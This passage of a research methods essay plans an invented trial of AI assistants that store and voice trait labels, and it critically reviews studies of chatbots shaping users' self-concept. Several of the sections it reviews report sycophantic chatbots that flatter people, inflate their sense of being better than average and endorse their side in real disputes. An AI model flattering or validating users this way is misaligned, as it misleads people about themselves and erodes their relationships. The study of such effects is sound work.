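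A trial that gives 200 people three trait labels each does not provide 600 independent observations, because someone who accepts one label may readily accept the others. A mixed model can allow for this by including each person's general tendency to move toward the assistant's labels.

These decisions belong in a preregistration, a dated public plan that the researchers file before they see any results. It should state the main outcome, the equation, the smallest effect of interest, what counts as hearing the label and how they will handle missing answers. It should also list the baseline variables in the equation, because Borm and colleagues warn that choosing them after looking at the data can produce spurious results.

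Zhao and colleagues preregistered an equation much like the one above, comparing baseline with the end of the study. Their main results instead come from a mixed model that uses all the waves and adds demographic variables. They disclosed both changes and reported that the alternatives gave similar results, which is the right way to depart from a plan. The planner trial can avoid such a departure by preregistering both analyses and stating which one is primary.

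### Making a null result mean something

If the difference isn't statistically significant, the labels may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

A trial can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. The researchers set lower and upper bounds in advance and run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is at or below the lower bound and one of the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound. If they reject both hypotheses, they treat the effect as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely inside the bounds.

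The bounds for the planner trial are ±0.14, because an effect of 0.2 on the people who hear the label averages 0.14 across the whole arm. With the planned sample, the results in standard deviations might look like this.

| Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.26 | The labels had an effect |
| 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 | −0.005 to 0.165 | Undecided |
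| 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.11 | Any effect is smaller than 0.14 |

A much larger trial could also find an effect that is clearly above zero and clearly too small to matter. If the true effect is zero, a trial needs only about 3% more people than the power calculation gives to have a 90% chance of reaching the last row.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants with the agreeable chatbot didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably than the average person (*d* = 0.06) or than the specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11). The p-values imply 90% intervals of roughly −0.03 to 0.15 and 0.01 to 0.21. The first interval rules out an effect of 0.2 but the second doesn't, so only the first result is good evidence that flattery had little effect on people's self-ratings.

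The researchers should run the same test on trust, the untouched trait, because a nonsignificant difference wouldn't show that the labels had no effect on it.

### What a mediation analysis can't prove

If the labels work, they may do so by changing behaviour. Someone who hears that she is a planner might start to plan more and then, as Bem's theory suggests, infer from her behaviour that she is a planner. A mediation analysis would estimate how much the label raised planning in the daily reports at week 8, and how strongly that planning predicted self-ratings at week 12. Multiplying the two estimates gives an "indirect effect" through behaviour.

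The second step, from planning to self-view, is the weak point because the researchers randomized the label but not the planning. A woman who starts a demanding job in week 5 may plan more and also come to see herself as a planner, whatever the assistant calls her. Her self-view could also have changed first and her habits afterwards. Measuring behaviour before the final self-rating makes that order less likely but does not rule out the effect of the new job.

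Published mediation percentages can look more exact than they are. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the agreeable chatbot's effect on where people preferred to seek advice, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they can't be separate shares of one effect. People who felt understood probably also found the chatbot helpful.

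Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to a companion chatbot or word games for three weeks and found no significant overall effect on social health. They then identified how human the chatbot seemed to people as a "key mechanism", and this was related to how much people wanted company. The study did not randomize either factor, so people who wanted company may have given higher answers to both sets of questions.

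A better way to test a mechanism is to randomize it. Half of each labelled arm could get an assistant that makes planning easy, with reminders and ready-made timetables, while the other half gets ordinary answers. If the label changes self-ratings much more when planning is easy, behaviour is probably part of the mechanism. This would require a second, much larger trial.

### Reading the results

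"Differ" in this table means that the planner arm scores higher than the improviser arm by more than chance would explain.

| What the trial finds | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Self-ratings differ at week 12, friends' ratings and voucher choices differ too, and trust is equivalent | Adoption, with good support |
| Self-ratings differ at week 12, but friends' ratings and voucher choices don't | Possible adoption. Answers given to please remain a serious alternative, especially if the difference is near 0.13 standard deviations |
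| Self-ratings differ at week 8, but friends' ratings don't and the difference is gone by week 12 | No adoption. People needed to keep hearing the label, or were being polite while they did |
| Self-ratings differ at week 12, and so does trust | Unclear. One label may have been more flattering, or different kinds of people may have left each arm |
| Both labelled arms score higher than the no-label arm, but they are equivalent to each other | An effect of compliments or attention, whatever the label |
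| Self-ratings differ even among people who never heard their label | The stored trait changed people through the assistant's replies, so the main result can't all be due to the label |
| Self-ratings differ, but the dropout bounds include zero | Undecided until a trial keeps more of its participants |
| Self-ratings don't differ, and the 90% interval stays within ±0.14 | Labels like these, used this often, have at most a very small lasting effect on average. Some people may still have changed |
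| Self-ratings don't differ, and the 90% interval extends beyond ±0.14 | Undecided. The trial was too small or its measures too noisy |

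## What existing chatbot studies can and cannot show

The planner trial is invented, but real experiments have tested whether chatbots change what people think of themselves. Of these, *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured self-concept most directly. Its chatbot almost never told people what they were like, so the study tests whether a chatbot can influence self-concept without giving people trait labels.

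### One conversation with GPT-4o

The researchers recruited 110 American adults online and analysed data from the 92 who finished. Participants rated themselves on 20 traits with sliders from 0 to 100, chatted with GPT-4o for nine minutes on average, and rated themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to choose from a list of personal topics, such as their most treasured memory or an accomplishment they were proud of, and the other half to choose from impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

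Everyone talked to the same model in its default style. To describe that style, the researchers had GPT-4o rate itself on the 20 traits 100 times and averaged its answers. They then measured how far each participant was from the model:

distance = |participant's rating − GPT-4o's rating|, added up over the 20 traits.

The ratings enter this sum as fractions, so 70 on the slider counts as 0.70.

| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Fall | Fall per trait, in slider points |
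|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.188 | 3.832 | 0.356 | 1.8 |
| Impersonal | 4.545 | 4.384 | 0.161 | 0.8 |

The fall was significantly larger for personal topics (p = 0.026). Li and colleagues conclude that people's self-concepts aligned with the chatbot's personality when the conversation was personal.

These changes are small. Ratings of a typical trait had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People's answers also moved up or down by an average of 7.8 points per trait between the two surveys, and most of this movement didn't bring them closer to GPT-4o.

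Li and colleagues randomized the topic but not the model's traits. Their experiment can show that personal topics moved people about one point per trait further toward GPT-4o's ratings than impersonal topics did. It can't show that GPT-4o's personality was the reason, because nobody talked to a chatbot with a different personality. They suggest varying the chatbot's traits in future work.

### Closer to the model or kinder to themselves

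Twelve of the 20 traits are flattering, such as "cheerful" and "sincere", and eight are unflattering, such as "selfish" and "whiny". GPT-4o rated itself more favorably than the average participant did on 16 of them, so someone who simply rated herself more favorably the second time would usually have moved closer to GPT-4o's ratings.

The two explanations make different predictions only for the other four traits (generous, organized, affectionate and loyal). Participants initially rated themselves higher on these traits than GPT-4o rated itself. The averages below come from the trait ratings Li and colleagues published for all 92 participants.

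| Traits | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 unflattering traits | 12.4 | 31.2 | 27.4 |
| 8 flattering traits on which GPT-4o rated itself higher | 76.3 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| 4 flattering traits on which GPT-4o rated itself lower | 70.1 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

In the first two rows, people's self-ratings moved toward GPT-4o's and also became kinder. In the last row, where they couldn't do both, they barely moved. Ratings of "loyal" and "affectionate" fell slightly toward GPT-4o's, while "generous" and "organized" rose slightly away from them. "Organized", the trait closest to planning, went from 74.4 to 75.0, although GPT-4o had given itself 68.1.

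Another check is to replace GPT-4o with an imaginary perfect person who scores 100 on every flattering trait and 0 on every unflattering one. The published averages imply that participants' distance from this person fell by 0.437, compared with 0.251 for their distance from GPT-4o. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who already rates herself above GPT-4o can get closer to the perfect person only by moving away from the model. Still, participants moved at least as clearly toward this ideal, which nobody had shown them, as toward the chatbot they had talked to.

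These changes might simply reflect a better mood. Several personal topics invited people to talk about what they were grateful for, proud of or fond of, and nine minutes of that could cheer people up. The largest changes fit this explanation, since people rated themselves about six points less cranky, hot-tempered and stingy, and five points more enthusiastic. People who moved closer to GPT-4o also tended to enjoy the conversation more. Writing about the same topics in a diary might have had a similar effect, but the experiment had no diary group to test this.

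Li and colleagues also checked whether participants had perceived GPT-4o's personality correctly. Participants' average ratings of GPT-4o correlated with its self-ratings at .954. But their average ratings of themselves, made before the conversation, also correlate with GPT-4o's self-ratings at more than .9. Both correlations are high largely because people and GPT-4o gave high ratings to nice traits and low ratings to nasty ones.

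The individual data might separate the two explanations. Some participants must have rated themselves as more cheerful than GPT-4o did, and alignment predicts that their ratings would fall. But unusually high ratings tend to fall anyway, so the researchers would need to compare people in the two topic groups who started with the same rating. A new experiment with two equally likeable chatbots, one outgoing and one reserved, would be better. The planner trial uses opposite labels for the same reason.

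### Noise, hidden feedback and pairs of people

Li and colleagues consider whether people answered more carefully the second time. Less noisy ratings would lie closer to almost any fixed profile, including GPT-4o's. They reply that this should have happened in both groups, but the distance to GPT-4o's profile fell significantly only for personal topics.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the distance fell in the other group too. The p-value for that fall was 0.279 after correcting for multiple comparisons and about 0.047 without the correction, so some of the fall in both groups could be noise. Noise should affect both groups equally, so the argument depends on the comparison between them, which had a p-value of 0.026.

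The analysis behind that figure adjusts for the number of turns in each conversation. The topic might have affected how long people talked, and adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can bias a comparison. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.06 without the adjustment. But the result became stronger (p = 0.011) when the researchers left out three people who had chosen to discuss their most unique personality trait. Because reasonable changes to the analysis change the result this much, the study needs to be repeated with more people.

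The other objection is that GPT-4o might have told people what they were like. The researchers searched all 1,919 turns for the traits on the scale and found explicit mentions in only 13, so direct feedback using those words can't explain much. But a keyword search would miss a remark like "what a thoughtful gift", which a person could take as a compliment on her generosity.

Li and colleagues also report that participants became more like one another. They compared all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics, and found that the average distance within a pair fell from 5.319 to 5.065. They treated the pairs as independent observations in their test, but each person appears in 45 pairs, so one person who changes her answers a lot changes the distance in all 45.

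This makes the result look far more certain than it is. The reported *t* was 10.0. With the same standardized effect and only 46 independent observations, it would be about 2.1, which is barely significant. A proper analysis would resample people instead of pairs and include the people who discussed impersonal topics, whom the published test leaves out. Even if the convergence is real, the model may not have caused it, because people who all rate themselves as less cranky and less selfish will also end up with more similar ratings.

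Participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the chat, with no later follow-up, and the researchers describe the changes as short-term. In the personal group, 33 of 46 people said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves, which makes it less likely that they changed their answers deliberately. They may still have cooperated less consciously, as Orne described.

The study suggests that the memory entries in the planner trial might change the assistant's own manner. With "User is an improviser" in memory, the assistant might sound more casual, and with "User is a planner" it might sound more methodical. If people do drift toward the personality of whatever they talk to, this difference could affect the trial's results even if the assistant never told users the label. The researchers can check for it before the trial by having the assistant rate its own planning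 and spontaneity 100 times with each entry in memory, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Coders should also compare the tone of real replies, since a model's description of itself may not match how it writes.

### What agreement does to self-ratings

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Sycophantic chatbots raised people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that people were just being kinder to themselves.

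*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed politics with chatbots. The first experiment used GPT-4o and had 1,083 American participants. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without special instructions, and a fourth talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other political issues. The third added Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that offered facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

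A chatbot's agreement with someone about gun control is no evidence that she is unusually empathetic. She seems to have come away from the conversation with a better opinion of herself in general, which extended to traits that nobody had mentioned. Comparing people given opposite labels cancels out this general effect, unlike comparing people given a label with people given none. The experiments also support the kinder reading of Li and colleagues' result, since GPT-4o may well have been encouraging in its default style.

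The lift may not last, since Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no significant rise in such self-ratings after three weeks with an agreeable chatbot. Perhaps the effect of flattery fades soon after the chat, or perhaps people get used to a chatbot that always agrees. The studies also differed in their topics, chatbots and the traits they asked about, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a self-rating taken just after a friendly chat is a poor guide to how people will rate themselves a month later.

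Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the narrower question of whether people thought they had been right in a conflict. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real dispute from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers designed the sycophantic chatbot to endorse people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

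| | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare sycophantic replies with replies that didn't endorse what the person had done. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. People who remember a quarrel may be less swayed because they have more evidence about it than the chatbot does, just as someone with a firm view of her own planning has more evidence about it than her assistant does. Other differences between the live chat and the written replies could also explain the smaller effects.

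Being right in one quarrel isn't a trait. Someone could decide she was right to leave a friend's party early and still think of herself as an inconsiderate guest. If a chatbot told a user every week for a year that she was right, she might come to think of herself as fair-minded, as Bem's theory would allow, but a single conversation can't show whether that happens.

The second experiment bears more directly on trait labels. The researchers told some people that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of the replies. The stated source made no significant difference to either judgment. If trait labels work the same way, an assistant's "you're a planner" might have about as much influence as a human coach's. But a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the two sources have equal influence, and the participants were judging an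 imaginary dispute rather than themselves.

People who saw the adviser as more objective were also more affected by its agreement. The researchers didn't randomize how objective the adviser seemed, so people may have called it objective because they liked its verdict. But Rathje and colleagues found that participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People could therefore be more likely to adopt a welcome label both because it is pleasant to hear and because it seems to come from a neutral source.

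### Believing what an AI says about oneself

The experiments so far changed how a chatbot behaved without having it describe anyone. In her MIT master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) instead gave people baseless statements about themselves and asked whether they believed them.

The 238 participants filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then received fictitious predictions about how they would invest and how their investments would turn out. One supposedly came from astrology, one from personality psychology, and one from an AI that had analysed their play. The researchers randomly gave half the participants positive predictions and the other half negative ones. Everyone rated how valid, personalized, reliable and useful the predictions were.

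People rated positive predictions higher on all four. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's, and participants' tendency to think analytically made no significant difference. Lee calls this kind of trust "rational superstition", a term from earlier work. These results show that AI's scientific reputation doesn't ensure that people judge its statements scientifically.

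This is a modern version of Forer's experiment, which Lee improved by randomizing how flattering the statements were. Like Forer, she measured acceptance. In her thesis she proposes a follow-up experiment to test whether such predictions change behaviour, but she did not run it there.

The result also supports pretesting "planner" and "improviser", since people may accept the more flattering label more readily.

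Some studies have looked at more than whether people accept the feedback. Li and colleagues cite work in which positive feedback from an AI improved people's self-concept, and criticism from face-assessment tools or from AI at work made it more negative. This feedback is closer to labelling than a chat about treasured memories is. But praise and criticism differ in pleasantness as well as in meaning, so these studies can't show that people adopted the particular description they heard.

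### Memory and time

A trial of stored labels also needs an assistant that remembers people, and it must run for enough weeks that the label could influence them. Researchers have met each of these requirements.

The closest match is the Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, which resembles the condition where the assistant acts on a trait but never states it. The trial did not assign traits at random, so it could compare having a profile with having none, but it could not compare one trait with another.

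Its questions about personalization focused on the assistant rather than the user. Participants said whether the replies felt generic, whether the assistant seemed to know them well, and whether they regretted disclosing anything. The exit survey for the planner trial could reuse these questions. If people in the planner arm are more likely than those in the improviser arm to feel that the assistant knows them well, the two labels weren't equally believable.

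Shimgekar and colleagues had their chatbot mention stored data from the wearable ring. People who used this chatbot wrote more about their bodies than people with a comparison chatbot without this memory (*d* = 0.56), but they didn't use significantly more words for distress or emotion.

Chat logs may not reliably measure self-concept, because people pick up the vocabulary of whoever they are talking to. A participant who types "as a planner, I'd like the early train" may only be repeating her assistant's wording.

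The study also shows how people reject a statement when they have something to check it against. One participant complained that the chatbot reported poor sleep after nights when the ring had given a high score. A user whose assistant calls her a planner can check that label only against her memories.

Participants may welcome being described. One participant who used the comparison chatbot wished it would look through past conversations for patterns of stress to discuss. A trial in which the assistant points out patterns would therefore give some users what they already want. That should make the label easier to deliver, but it could also make those users less critical of it.

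Large trials over several weeks are possible. The experiment in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* ran from 12 to 30 December 2025, with more than 4,700 people in each group. By the planner trial's formula, two groups of that size could detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations with 90% power, even without baseline ratings, if everyone answered a questionnaire. If only one in ten did, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.21, and the people who answered might not be typical.

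Ibrahim's trial and Guingrich and Graziano's each lasted three weeks. Fang and others also ran a longitudinal randomized trial on the psychosocial effects of chatbot use, from which Li and colleagues took their conversation topics. Keeping people in a study for eight weeks is harder and more expensive, but it wouldn't require a new kind of experiment.

### The studies against the requirements

None of these studies had an assistant tell users randomly assigned trait labels from its memory and then measured their self-concept after the labelling stopped. Dash and colleagues studied real memory entries, but they examined what ChatGPT had stored, not how hearing it affected users. A company could have run the missing experiment privately, since it would need only small changes to an existing product.

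In the table, "follow-up" means measuring people again after the chatbot's influence has ended, and a dash means the study's main reported results include nothing of the kind. The last column lists any feature that makes people less likely to give answers meant to please, even if the researchers included it for another reason.

| Study | Label voiced | Label randomized | Stored memory | Follow-up | Outcome other than a questionnaire | Demand control |
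|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Almost never | No, only the topic | No | No | No | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | No, it affirmed opinions | No, only how agreeable it was | No | – | Which chatbot people chose | Partial, as the chats weren't about the traits |
| Cheng and colleagues | No, it affirmed actions | No, only whether it affirmed them | No | – | A message to the other person, in the imagined disputes | Partial, as the stated source made no clear difference |
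| Lee | A prediction, not a trait | Yes, positive or negative | No | – | – | A cover story |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No, it used traits silently | No, only whether it had a profile | Yes | – | – | A chatbot without a profile for comparison |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Facts about the body, not traits | No | Yes | – | Words people used in the chats | A chatbot without the memory for comparison |
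| *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* | No | No, only the chatbot's persona | – | – | Use of the service | Partial, as people were using an ordinary product |
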